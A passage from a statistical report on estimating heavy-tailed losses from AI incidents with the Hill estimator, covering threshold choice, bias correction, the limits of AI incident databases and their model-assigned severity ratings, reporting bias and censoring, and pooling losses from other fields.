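A popular method in network research chooses the threshold above which the losses look most like a power law. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) sets out the steps:

1. For each candidate k, calculate the Hill estimate.
2. Find the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed share of losses below any given size and the share that the fitted Pareto tail predicts.
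3. Choose the k with the smallest distance.

The method depends on distinguishing a poor fit from random variation, which is much larger in a small sample. In the twelve-loss record, the distance is smallest at k = 9, where it is 0.166 and the estimate of γ is 1.20. But the distances at k = 8 and k = 10 are within 0.01 of that minimum, while a single loss moves the observed share by 0.11.

The method has problems in large samples too. Belzile and Davison cite a proof that its thresholds tend to be too high and that its mean squared error is larger than that of the Hill estimator at the best k. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) argues that there is no justification for minimising this particular distance, and reports that the accompanying test rejected a power-law tail in simulated data that had one.

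#### Bootstrap selection

Bootstrap methods try to estimate the mean squared error itself. A bootstrap draws artificial samples from the recorded losses, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate in each. The standard version misses the bias of the Hill estimator. Peter Hall's solution in 1990 was to draw samples smaller than the record, find the best k for that size and scale it up, but the scaling factor depends on ρ. Danielsson and colleagues published a version in 2001 that uses two sample sizes to avoid assuming a value for ρ:

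1. Draw many samples of size m₁, smaller than n. Find k₁, the value that minimises the average squared difference between the Hill estimate and a second estimate of γ. Both aim at the same number, so their difference should be near zero and the true γ is not needed.
2. Repeat this with samples of size m₂ = m₁²/n to find k₂.
3. For the full record, use k₁²/k₂, with a correction for ρ that the two runs also supply.

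With 36 losses and m₁ = 18, each sample in the second set has only nine losses. If k₁ is 4 and k₂ is 2, the calculated k is 8 before the correction. If k₂ is 1 instead, it is 16. Belzile and Davison warn that the calculated k can be zero or larger than the whole sample.

A large sample does not guarantee a stable estimate either. Dacorogna and colleagues applied this method to losses in cyber-crime complaints to the French Gendarmerie. The estimate of γ was 0.61 using the 557 largest losses and 1.15 using all 60,985 positive losses. Adding the smaller losses changed the implied mean loss from finite to infinite. The researchers advise disregarding estimates like the second because the threshold for including losses was too low.

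#### Splitting the body from the tail

Another approach is to model all the losses together and estimate the threshold as one of the parameters. Dacorogna and colleagues use a lognormal distribution for ordinary losses, a generalised Pareto distribution for extreme ones, and an exponential distribution for those in between. Requiring the three pieces to join smoothly reduces the number of free parameters from ten to four: two for the ordinary losses, the threshold and γ. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the body of the distribution and fitting its tail until both converge.

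Modelling ordinary losses together with the tail uses more of the data, but the estimate of γ then depends on having the right model for ordinary losses. In simulations with 10,000 losses, a true γ of 0.8 and an exponential bridge in the data, the full algorithm gave an average estimate of 0.825. A version without the bridge gave 1.01 and set the threshold so high that only about one loss in 10,000 exceeded it. The smallest samples tested, of 1,000 losses, gave the worst results. Twelve losses are too few to estimate four parameters, let alone check the shape of the body.

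#### A guarantee that needs more data

*Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) gives a rule for choosing k that needs no second-order assumptions. The rule has an explicit error guarantee for finite samples and aims for a k that is good enough instead of optimal. It considers only values of k for which the random error, at the chosen confidence level, is below half of γ. Ten losses are too few to meet that requirement at 95% confidence, because even for an exact Pareto tail, the Hill estimate from ten losses is off by more than half of γ about one time in ten. By the paper's simple bound, meeting it takes about 66 losses above the threshold, and more if the analyst compares several values of k.

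#### How far the methods disagree

Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 losses above the threshold, whatever the sample size. They applied more than 30 methods of choosing k to standard data sets. The chosen k ranged from 6 to 153 for 154 high levels of the River Nidd in Yorkshire, and from 17 to 1,796 for 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses. No method was best across their simulations.

The choice of k matters less when different choices give similar estimates. Dacorogna and colleagues applied twelve methods to the 557 largest French cyber losses and got values of γ from 0.61 to 0.82, all of which imply a finite mean and an infinite variance. But *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023), which also used a method for choosing the threshold, found an infinite mean in most of its cyber data. The two studies used different data, so the choice of k may not explain the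 difference. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) compared estimators on the same 3,792 cyber losses and found that the estimates varied enough to move insurance premiums from affordable to prohibitive.

### Correcting the bias

An analyst can estimate the bias and subtract it instead of using a small k to avoid it. Under the second-order condition, the scaled gaps i × ln(X(i)/X(i+1)) have means of about γ + b × (i/(k+1))^(−ρ) rather than a shared mean of γ, where b is the departure from a power law at the threshold. Fitting this curve and extending it back to i = 0 gives a corrected estimate of γ.

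The correction makes the estimate much noisier. Even if ρ is known, estimating b from the same k losses multiplies the variance by about ((1−ρ)/ρ)², which is 4 for ρ = −1 and 9 for ρ = −0.5. In the invented record, a least-squares fit to all eleven gaps changes the estimate from 1.47 to 0.39 if ρ = −1. If ρ = −0.5, it changes the estimate to −0.30, which is impossible for a heavy tail. With a sample of thousands, the analyst can estimate the correction from many more losses than the k in the Hill estimate, which removes most of the extra variance.

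The moment estimator takes a different route. It uses M₁, the average log-excess (the Hill estimate), and M₂, the average squared log-excess:

γ̂ = M₁ + 1 − ½ × [1 − M₁²/M₂]^(−1).

For an exact Pareto tail in a large sample, M₂ is twice M₁², so the last two terms cancel and leave the Hill estimate. Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues note that the moment estimator has a lower bias than the Hill estimator. It can also return zero or a negative number, so using it does not require assuming a heavy tail. A third option is to fit the generalised Pareto form by maximum likelihood, which can also give zero or negative estimates. The table uses large-sample formulas to compare the estimators' standard errors when ten losses exceed the threshold.

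| Estimator | Variance | Standard error, γ = 0.5 | Standard error, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | γ²/k | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Moment | (1 + γ²)/k | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Generalised Pareto, maximum likelihood | (1 + γ)²/k | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Bias-corrected Hill, ρ = −1 | 4γ²/k | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Bias-corrected Hill, ρ = −0.5 | 9γ²/k | 0.47 | 0.95 |

In the invented record, the moment estimates at k = 3, 5 and 8 are −0.07, 0.36 and 0.60, compared with Hill estimates of 0.91, 0.99 and 1.14. The lower moment estimates do not show that the tail is light, because the moment estimator has its own bias in small samples. With five losses from an exact Pareto tail, the ratio M₂/M₁² averages 1.67 instead of 2, which alone lowers a typical estimate by about 0.25.

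Correcting the Hill estimator for bias helps when the lower bias allows a much larger k. At ρ = −1, the corrected estimator needs four times as many losses above the threshold to match the variance of the ordinary one, and a record with only ten large losses doesn't have enough.

### Reporting a range instead of one value

For a small record, it is sensible to choose a range of k before looking at the estimates, then report the estimate and interval at each value so that readers can see which conclusions depend on k. In the invented record of twelve losses, the estimate crosses 1 as k changes, but every interval from k = 3 to k = 8 contains 1, so we can't tell whether the mean is finite at any k in that range.

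If an analyst picks k after seeing the plot, the stated 95% interval is too narrow because it assumes that k does not depend on the losses. When the analyst picks k from a level stretch, the random variation that made the plot level there also shifted the estimate, and the interval does not account for the values of k that the analyst rejected. If five intervals each miss the true γ 5% of the time, the chance that at least one misses it could be as high as 25%, although the overlap in their data makes the real figure lower.

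A cautious remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error among the candidate values of k, as Lederer and colleagues do in their proof. With five candidates, each interval must be a 99% interval. The interval at k = 5 widens from 0.48–3.05 to 0.39–4.59, and the analyst may then choose any of the five candidates.

*Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (2014) describes another remedy, a bootstrap that chooses the threshold again in every artificial sample, so that the spread of estimates includes the uncertainty about k. It works poorly with twelve losses, because about 35% of the artificial samples would leave out the $90 million loss and most would contain several copies of other losses. It also doesn't account for the bias.

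Allowing for bias requires an assumption from outside the record. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (Sasaki and Wang, 2022) proves that no interval can have the shortest possible length and also keep its stated coverage across all the tails close to a given one. It instead proposes widening the interval by the worst bias that those tails could produce. In a rough version for the invented record, with ρ = −1 and β between −1 and 1, the bias at k = 5 is at most 21% of γ in either direction, and the interval widens from 0.48–3.05 to about 0.40–3.85. Twelve losses cannot confirm these assumptions about β and ρ, so the analyst has to state them alongside the interval.

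## Can AI incident records support a tail estimate?

The Hill estimator needs a list of monetary losses, which public records of AI incidents rarely include. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known records, collects news reports that members of the public submit. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026).

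The loss is public for a few incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a scam that used AI to steal $25.6 million. For other incidents, the only figure is what a plaintiff demands, or there is no figure. No one appears to have published a Hill estimate based on monetary losses from AI incidents.

Abraham and colleagues argue that incident databases cannot measure risk, because nobody knows how much people use each system or what share of failures reaches the press. Missing data on use does not affect the estimate of γ, but incomplete reporting does if large losses are more or less likely than small ones to become public.

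### Severity ratings by a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the database. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes how his tool produces them. A language model summarises the reports on an incident and produces a structured list of the harms. In a separate request, the model then rates the severity of each type of harm. This second request includes only the list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

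In spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents may have a rating one or two points from a human's, and that a few were much further off. Errors were rarer in quantitative categories than in qualitative ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now states on its *AI Incident Tracker* page that the model's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. That is good enough for sorting incidents into groups, but a tail estimate depends on a handful of ratings at the top of the scale, so even a low error rate can change it greatly.

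*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are at level 1 and 10 are at level 5, which leaves 322 at the other levels. Level 1 means negligible harm and, according to the MIT page, includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The model therefore rated direct financial harm above negligible in at most 332 incidents (22%).

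In a separate set of ratings for autonomous vehicles, 96% of incidents are in the two lowest levels. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025, of which 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and 3 substantial. None was rated severe, although the 75 include fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. The ratings measure an incident's impact on national security, so they aren't a reliable guide to which incidents did the most harm, let alone which cost the most.

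### Why the Hill estimator fails on ratings

Ratings are ordinal, so we know that level 4 is worse than level 2 but not how many times worse. The Hill estimator uses ratios, so its result depends on the numbers chosen for the levels. To study trends, Abraham and colleagues assigned weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 to the levels, from negligible to severe. For their 75 incidents with k = 3, the Hill estimate is ln(3/2) = 0.41 if we use the ratings and ln(10/3) = 1.20 if we use the weights. The first estimate implies a finite mean loss and the second an infinite one.

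Ties cause another problem. Ten incidents in the MIT data share the top rating of 5 for direct financial harm. For any k up to 9, the threshold is also 5, so every log-excess is ln(5/5) = 0 and the estimate of γ is 0. At k = 10, the estimate jumps to 0.22 if the next incident is rated 4. The scale also stops at 5, so a loss just inside the top level gets the same rating as one a hundred times larger, and the ratings omit the differences that the Hill estimator measures.

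Giudici and colleagues use a score from *AI Harmonics* (2025) that is meant to require only the order of the levels. The score can rank types of harm by how far their ratings lean towards the top of the scale, but it cannot give the probability of a $1 billion loss.

### Estimating γ from dollar bands

Ratings become more useful if each level covers a known range of losses. Suppose N₁ incidents exceed a loss u₁, and N₂ of them also exceed a higher loss u₂. For a Pareto tail, the chance that a loss above u₁ also exceeds u₂ is (u₂/u₁)^(−1/γ). Setting this equal to the observed share, N₂/N₁, and solving for γ gives

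γ̂ = ln(u₂/u₁) / ln(N₁/N₂).

The estimate needs only two counts and two dollar amounts. Its standard error, as a share of γ, is about √(1/N₂ − 1/N₁) / ln(N₁/N₂). Grouping the losses into bands discards little information if the bands are well placed. For example, when a fifth of the incidents above u₁ also exceed u₂, the standard error is about 24% larger than that of a Hill estimate from the exact amounts of all N₁ losses.

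An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database defines its levels in words, without dollar bounds, and includes harm that nearly occurred. Mylius describes the tracker's scale as having quantifiable criteria. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives dollar bounds for its own scale, which is partly adapted from one Mylius released in 2024.

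| Level | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|
| 1, negligible | below $10,000 |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion or more |

There is a gap between levels 4 and 5 because Saeri and colleagues raised the start of the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion. They made the change while preparing a survey of AI experts, because testers thought $10 billion was too low for a catastrophe. The tracker's top level probably still starts at $10 billion.

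With that bound, u₁ is $10,000, u₂ is $10 billion, N₁ is at most 332 and N₂ is 10. If N₁ is 332, the estimate of γ is ln(1,000,000)/ln(33.2), or about 3.9. A smaller N₁ would raise it. The standard error is 9% of the estimate, and a 95% interval runs from about 3.3 to 4.8.

This result is not credible. The published estimates for cyber losses and nuclear accidents that Chen and Wang collected only go up to about 1.7. With γ = 3.9, more than half of all losses above $10 billion would also exceed $100 billion, and nearly a third would exceed $1 trillion. If the ten incidents at level 5 were rated correctly, they cost at least $100 billion in total, whereas the notable AI losses that Trout and colleagues describe are in the tens of millions. The most likely explanation is that most of the ten do not belong at level 5. The model may have rated an alleged loss, a fall in a company's share price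 or the total cost of a category of fraud.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | N₁ | N₂ | Estimate of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as rated, top level from $10 billion | 332 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Top level from $100 billion | 332 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Only three of the ten belong at the top level | 332 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Ten times as many losses above $10,000 as recorded | 3,320 | 10 | 2.4 |

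A starting point of $10,000 is also far too low for a tail estimate, since it requires one power law to hold from a small fraud to a national disaster. Starting at $1 million (level 3) would be better. Giudici and colleagues do not give the number of incidents at level 3 or above, but we can estimate it from their figures. Their score for direct financial harm is 0.3063. On a scale from 0 to 5, the score equals (average rating + 0.5)/6, so the average rating is 1.34. Their other indices imply that only about four incidents are at level 0. Given that and the average, between 85 and 165 incidents must be at level 3 or above. The estimate of γ from $1 million upwards is then between 3.3 and 4.3, which is no more believable.

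Anyone with the full data could drop the top level and compare the number of losses above $1 million with the number above $100 million. That would remove or at least reduce the influence of the ten doubtful ratings, because an incident wrongly rated 5 may still belong at level 4. Someone would need to check the amounts for perhaps a hundred incidents, and the exact losses, where public, would then be more useful than the ratings.

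### Putting a cost on incidents

When an incident has no published loss, an analyst can try to estimate one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) does this to price insurance for AI agents. It links the actions an agent takes, such as deleting records or making payments, to the ways they could cost money. It uses a public database of cyber incidents to check that these categories cover real events, and published losses to check that its amounts are plausible. It does not use the published losses to estimate how often events occur, because they cover tasks unevenly.

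The same caution applies to estimating γ from a list of published losses. If someone compiled the list by looking for striking examples, large losses are overrepresented, and the estimate partly reflects how the compiler chose them.

Modelled costs can make the estimate of γ too low. If an analyst gives every incident in a category the category's average cost, the variation within the category disappears and extreme losses look like ordinary ones.

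Multiplying the number of people affected by a cost per person keeps more of the variation in losses. If the cost per person has a much lighter tail than the number of people, the total has the same tail index as the number of people. An error in the average cost per person doesn't change the Hill estimate, because it multiplies every loss by the same factor. But the method only works for incidents that harm many people by similar amounts, so it would badly underestimate a fraud that costs a single company $25.6 million. The tracker's data include fields for the number of people affected, though news reports are often vague about that number too.

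### Small incidents that never make the news

Losses below the threshold do not enter the Hill estimate of γ, so omitting them does not change it. Omitting them does bias extrapolation to extreme losses, which uses the share of all losses that exceed the threshold. If a database contains 100 of 1,000 losses, including all those above the threshold, the estimated chance that an incident causes an extreme loss is ten times too high.

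The estimate of γ is too high if, above the threshold, larger losses are more likely to be recorded. If losses have a Pareto tail and the chance of recording a loss of size x is proportional to x^a, the recorded losses have a tail index of 1/(1/γ − a) instead of γ. For example, if γ is 1 and a loss ten times larger is 1.5 times as likely to reach the database, a is 0.18 and the recorded losses have a tail index of 1.21. Raising the threshold to a level above which every loss makes the news removes this bias, but leaves fewer losses to work with.

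Autonomous vehicles offer a rare chance to check press coverage against official records, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than 4 incidents, and the correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its reported collisions fell almost to zero, but the database's count rose slightly. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage. They conclude that media-based data underrepresent minor events and overrepresent high-profile ones. This suggests that such data bias estimates of γ upward, although high-profile incidents don't necessarily cause large financial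 losses.

Laws that require companies to report incidents could help. Booth (2026) notes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of only the most serious incidents. This is a major limitation for counting incidents, but it would be harmless for estimating γ if the law defined "serious" by a fixed dollar amount, companies reported every loss above that amount, and the threshold for the Hill estimate were at least as high. A complete list of thirty large losses would be more useful for estimating γ than a partial list of a thousand losses of all sizes.

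### Large losses that stay secret

Companies have good reasons to settle their most expensive cases confidentially, which biases the estimate of γ downwards. If a loss ten times larger is half as likely to become public, a true γ of 1 becomes 0.77 in the recorded losses. Press coverage and secrecy therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions. Nobody has measured either effect for monetary AI losses, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

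A trimmed Hill estimator can correct for missing losses at the top. The ordinary Hill estimate is the average of the scaled gaps i × ln(X(i)/X(i+1)) from i = 1 to k, where X(i) is the i-th largest loss. If the sizes of the m largest losses are unknown, the analyst keeps their places in the ranking and averages only the gaps from i = m + 1 to k. The variance is γ²/(k − m), so each unknown loss raises the variance as much as removing one observation would.

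In the invented record of twelve losses, suppose one company secretly settled a case for more than $90 million. The $90 million loss is then the second-largest, the $40 million loss the third-largest, and so on. With the threshold still at $11 million, correcting for the missing loss raises the estimate from 0.99 to 1.41. Two such settlements would raise it to 1.83. The correction requires knowing how many losses are missing and that all of them are larger than the largest recorded one. If the missing losses are instead a random selection from those above the threshold, their absence doesn't bias the ordinary estimate but does increase its variance.

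The same estimator can reduce the effect of large but unreliable figures, such as the damages a plaintiff demands. The analyst needs to be sure that the loss belongs at the top of the ranking, but doesn't need to know its exact size.

Another possibility is that losses above some level never become public. The record is then truncated, and the number of missing losses is unknown. The method that Aban and colleagues developed for losses with a real maximum also applies to a maximum on what reaches the record. If that maximum is T and the threshold is u, the average log-excess of the recorded losses should equal

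γ − L/(e^(L/γ) − 1), where L = ln(T/u),

and the analyst solves for γ. In the invented record, the estimate is 1.05 if losses above $1 billion stay secret, and about 3.5 if losses above $100 million do. With five losses, then, the result depends mostly on the assumed maximum. If the average log-excess is more than half of L, the equation has no positive solution at all.

### Capped, unsettled and rounded amounts

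An insurer records what it paid, and a policy limit caps that payment. Capped records are censored, meaning that the true loss is at least as large as the recorded amount. Unlike truncated data, censored data still include an entry for each large loss. Treating capped payments as full losses makes the estimate of γ too low.

The correction comes from maximizing the likelihood. An exact log-excess y contributes the exponential density, e^(−y/γ)/γ, and a capped one contributes the probability of exceeding y, e^(−y/γ). If the k log-excesses, including the capped ones, add up to S and r of them are exact, the log-likelihood is −r ln γ − S/γ, which is highest at γ = S/r. The censored Hill estimator therefore divides S by the number of exact losses instead of by k.

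If a policy limit had cut the $90 million loss in the invented record to $50 million, the ordinary estimate would be 0.87 and the censored estimate would be 1.09. The full losses give 0.99. The standard error of the censored estimate is about γ/√r, which is half of γ in this example.

This method works only if the analyst knows which amounts hit a limit and the limits are unrelated to the losses. They probably are related, because companies that could suffer larger losses tend to buy more cover. A company that reached a low limit may therefore have had little more to lose, in which case the correction overestimates γ.

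Unsettled claims present a similar problem. The amount paid so far is a lower limit on the final cost, so an analyst can treat an open claim as censored. But expensive lawsuits usually take longer, so open claims are likely to be larger than the method assumes, and the estimate would still be too low. Waiting for claims to close avoids this but excludes the most recent AI systems. Even news coverage can be slow. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an autonomous vehicle incident and a report about it.

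Rounded figures are a smaller concern. Rounding the invented losses to one significant figure, with $25 million becoming $30 million, changes the estimate at k = 5 from 0.99 to 1.08. Most of this change comes from the threshold, which falls from $11 million to $10 million. Rounding can bias the estimate in either direction. An analyst who knows the rounding rule can treat each figure as a range, as with the dollar bands. For phrases such as "tens of millions", the range is wide enough to change the standard error noticeably.

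### One failure counted as many

One defective model might cost a thousand businesses $1 million each. If the record lists every claim separately, no claim exceeds a $10 million threshold. The tail estimate then leaves out a $1 billion event, and the tail of losses per failure looks too light.

When the separate claims are large enough to pass the threshold, they also make the estimate look more precise than it is. If ten large claims come from only two failures, and the claims from each failure are similar in size, the typical error is 71% of γ, as it would be with two independent losses, instead of the 32% expected from ten.

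The remedy is to add up all the claims from one failure before ranking the losses, which requires knowing what caused each claim. According to Booth, the AI Incident Database merges reports about the same event into one entry. This prevents a widely covered event from counting several times, but it does not connect separate events that share a cause. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. In those cases it is often impossible to tell whether the same model caused several losses.

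The choice between claims and failures also depends on who will use the estimate. A business buying insurance needs the tail of its own loss, while a regulator or a reinsurer, which insures insurers, needs the total loss from each failure. A record that mixes claims with failure totals does not give an estimate of either.

### A distribution that changes as AI changes

Pooling several years of AI incident records mixes losses from different technologies. From 2021 to 2025, the share of incidents involving fraud and scams rose every year and the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*. Booth reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

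The Hill estimator still works when the distribution of losses changes over time, as long as the losses are independent and share a tail index. Suppose that losses in each year follow a Pareto distribution with the same γ, but that their typical size grows as companies use AI for more valuable work. Above a threshold that is high enough for every year, a loss's log-excess is exponential with mean γ, whichever year it comes from. The Hill estimate is therefore unbiased, and its variance is still γ²/k. The same holds if the number of incidents grows.

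If γ itself changes, the estimate mixes the different values and leans towards the heavier tail. Suppose half of the losses above u have γ = 0.5 and the other half have γ = 1. Comparing the number of losses above u with the number above 10u gives an estimate of 0.79. Comparing the numbers above 10u and 100u gives 0.96, because almost all the losses that large come from the heavier tail. The estimate is right if both types of incident continue. It is too high if the heavier-tailed type has since disappeared, and too low if a type with an even heavier tail has only just begun to appear.

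The evidence on whether AI losses are becoming more severe is weak. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found no trend in the number of incidents but a slight rise when they weighted each one by severity. They calculated this rise from the national-security ratings and the arbitrary weights, and it was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

An analyst can test whether γ has changed by estimating it separately from the earlier and later halves of the losses. With five large losses in each half, one estimate would have to be 3.7 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of γ, each half would need about 33 large losses. Until AI records contain that many, analysts who assume a constant γ have to justify it by explaining how the losses arise. Using only the latest incidents makes the assumption safer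 but leaves even fewer large losses.

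## Does pooling independent losses from other domains help?

Pooling combines the Hill estimate for AI losses with estimates from other fields, on the assumption that they all share one γ. *Modeling panels of extremes* (2022) calls the idea "very attractive" because extreme observations are always scarce. If the assumption holds, adding a hundred large losses from a better-documented field can cut the variance of an estimate based on ten AI losses by about 90%. But the pooled estimate can be worse than one from the ten AI losses alone if the assumption fails, and ten losses are too few to tell whether it does.

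### Weighted averages of Hill estimates

Daouia and colleagues calculate a Hill estimate in each sample and take a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. In the simplest case there are two samples: the target, with k₁ losses above its threshold, and the source, with k₂ losses above its own. The pooled estimate is

γ̂ = (1 − w) × γ̂₁ + w × γ̂₂,

where w is the weight on the source. If the samples are independent and share γ, its variance is

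γ² × [(1 − w)²/k₁ + w²/k₂].

The variance is smallest when the weights are proportional to the numbers of large losses, so that w = k₂/(k₁ + k₂). It is then γ²/(k₁ + k₂), the same as for a single Hill estimate from all the large losses together.

Suppose γ = 1, with ten large losses in the target and 100 in the source. The target's own estimate has a variance of 0.10. Pooling the two estimates with 91% of the weight on the source lowers the variance to 0.009. A plain average would have a variance of 0.028, three times as large, because it gives too much weight to the estimate from ten losses.

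Pooling narrows the interval for an extreme loss even more. In the example with 100 recorded losses, ten of them above $10 million, the 95% interval for the one-in-a-thousand loss ran from about $150 million to $150 billion. With a pooled estimate of 1 from 110 large losses, it runs from about $470 million to $2.7 billion.

Independence matters because shared events add no new information. Suppose the two samples record the same events, with equal k, and have tail dependence λ, the limiting probability that one quantity is extreme given that its pair is. The covariance of the two Hill estimates is then λγ²/k, and their average has variance

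(γ²/k) × (1 + λ)/2.

Averaging the estimates from two samples halves the variance if the samples are independent (λ = 0), but doesn't reduce it if their extremes always coincide (λ = 1). Since λ can't be negative, dependence between extremes never reduces the variance of a plain average, although there is a different way to benefit from it with coupled data. An analyst who pools AI and cyber losses therefore needs to remove incidents that appear in both records. In simulations by Daouia and colleagues, 95% intervals that ignored strong dependence contained the true γ as little as 75% of the time.

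Daouia and colleagues also derive weights that minimise mean squared error instead of variance. The bias they allow for comes from tails that are not exactly Pareto. If the source estimate has a bias of b and the target estimate has none, the best weight on the source is

w = (γ²/k₁) / (γ²/k₁ + γ²/k₂ + b²).

In the central example, a bias of 0.2 lowers the weight from 91% to 67%, and the mean squared error is 0.033, compared with 0.042 under proportional weights. The analyst has to estimate b from the second-order parameters, and estimates of those parameters are very noisy in small samples. These weights also don't protect against a source with a different γ, because the theory behind them assumes a shared γ.

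### How different can the tails be?

Suppose the source's tail index is γ + d. Pooling then adds a bias of w × d. With proportional weights, and ignoring the small effect of d on the variance, the mean squared error is

γ²/(k₁ + k₂) + [k₂/(k₁ + k₂)]² × d².

If d is 0.5 in the central example, the pooled estimate has a bias of 0.45 and a mean squared error of about 0.22, more than double the 0.10 for the estimate from the target's data alone. The exact error is 0.23 if the source has the heavier tail and 0.21 if it has the lighter one, so the direction of the difference hardly matters.

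Pooling helps as long as this error is below γ²/k₁. The variance it saves is γ²/k₁ − γ²/(k₁ + k₂), which equals γ²k₂/[k₁(k₁ + k₂)]. Setting the squared bias equal to this saving and solving for d gives the break-even condition:

|d| < γ × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂).

In the example, the limit is 0.33, so pooling helps only if the source's γ is between about 0.67 and 1.33. A larger source barely changes the limit. With unlimited source data, it would be γ/√k₁, or 0.32, the standard error of the estimate from the target data alone.

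Estimates within a single field can differ by more than that. Dacorogna and colleagues estimated γ at 0.61 to 0.82 for French cyber-crime losses, while the published cyber estimates that Chen and Wang collected are all about 1.4 or higher. These estimates come from different data and methods, so the true gap may be smaller, but they do not support using a single γ for all cyber losses, let alone applying it to AI losses.

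Pooling the wrong source also produces a misleadingly narrow interval. If AI losses have γ = 1 and the source has γ = 0.5, the pooled estimate averages 0.55. With the $10 million threshold, a typical 95% interval for the one-in-a-thousand loss would run from about $80 million to $210 million. This misses the true figure of $1 billion, which the wider interval from the ten AI losses alone contained.

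If an analyst knew the size of the difference but not its direction, the best weight would be the one given above, with d in place of b. The source would then be worth

1 / (1/k₂ + d²/γ²)

additional target losses. With d = 0.5 and γ = 1, the 100 source losses are worth about 3.8 AI losses, and a million source losses would be worth only four. With d = 0.1, the 100 losses are worth 50. Finding a source with a similar tail is therefore far more valuable than finding a large one.

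### Testing whether the tail indices are equal

Daouia and colleagues advise testing for equal tail indices before pooling, unless there are strong reasons to believe in equality. For independent samples, the test has four steps:

1. Calculate the Hill estimate in each sample and estimate its variance as γ̂²/k.
2. Average the estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated variance.
3. In each sample, square the gap between the estimate and this average and divide by the estimated variance. The sum over all samples is the test statistic, Λ.
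4. Compare Λ with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of samples. For two samples, a value above 3.84 rejects equality at the 5% level.

With two samples, the statistic reduces to

Λ = (γ̂₁ − γ̂₂)² / (γ̂₁²/k₁ + γ̂₂²/k₂).

If ten AI losses give an estimate of 1.0 and 100 source losses give 1.5, Λ is 0.25/(0.1 + 0.0225), or about 2.0. The test does not reject equality, but a true difference of that size would more than double the error of the pooled estimate.

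The test often misses differences large enough to make pooling harmful. When both tail indices are close to 1, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.33, so the test rejects only when the estimates differ by about 0.65, or 1.96 standard errors. It therefore detects a true difference of 0.65 about half the time and a true difference of 0.5 about a third of the time. The break-even difference, above which pooling does harm, is exactly one standard error whatever the sample sizes, and in large samples the test detects a difference of that size only 17% of the time. Collecting more losses does not fix this, because the break-even difference shrinks along with the standard error.

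With ten losses, the test is also worse at detecting a difference when AI losses have the heavier tail, which is when pooling underestimates the probability of a catastrophe. The formula calculates the target's standard error from the target's own estimate, so a higher estimate gets a larger standard error. For exact Pareto tails with γ = 1 in the target, the test rejects about 39% of the time if the source has γ = 1.5, but only about 16% of the time if the source has γ = 0.5.

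A test based on the ratio of the estimates detects that case more often. If both tails are exactly Pareto with the same γ, γ̂₁/γ̂₂ follows an F distribution with 2k₁ and 2k₂ degrees of freedom. In the example, the test rejects equality if the ratio is below 0.47 or above 1.78. It detects a source with γ = 0.5 about 60% of the time, but a source with γ = 1.5 only 18% of the time. At the break-even difference, it fails to reject equality at least 70% of the time.

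Rejection does not prove that the two samples have different γ either. Both tests assume that bias from the choice of threshold is negligible, so they can reject equality when γ is the same if one threshold is too low.

Daouia and colleagues applied their test to car insurance claims in five US states, with 798 to 3,150 claims per state, and found no sign of unequal tails. That result is convincing because the samples are large and the claims are the same kind. With ten AI losses and a source from another field, failing to reject equal tails is not a reason to pool.

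### Giving the source less weight

A smaller weight reduces the possible gain, but also the harm if the tails differ. The table compares several rules in the central example, using the normal approximation and ignoring the effect of d on the variance.

| Rule | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25% weight on the source | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
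| 50% weight on the source | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Proportional weights (91%) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Proportional weights if the test passes, otherwise target alone | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
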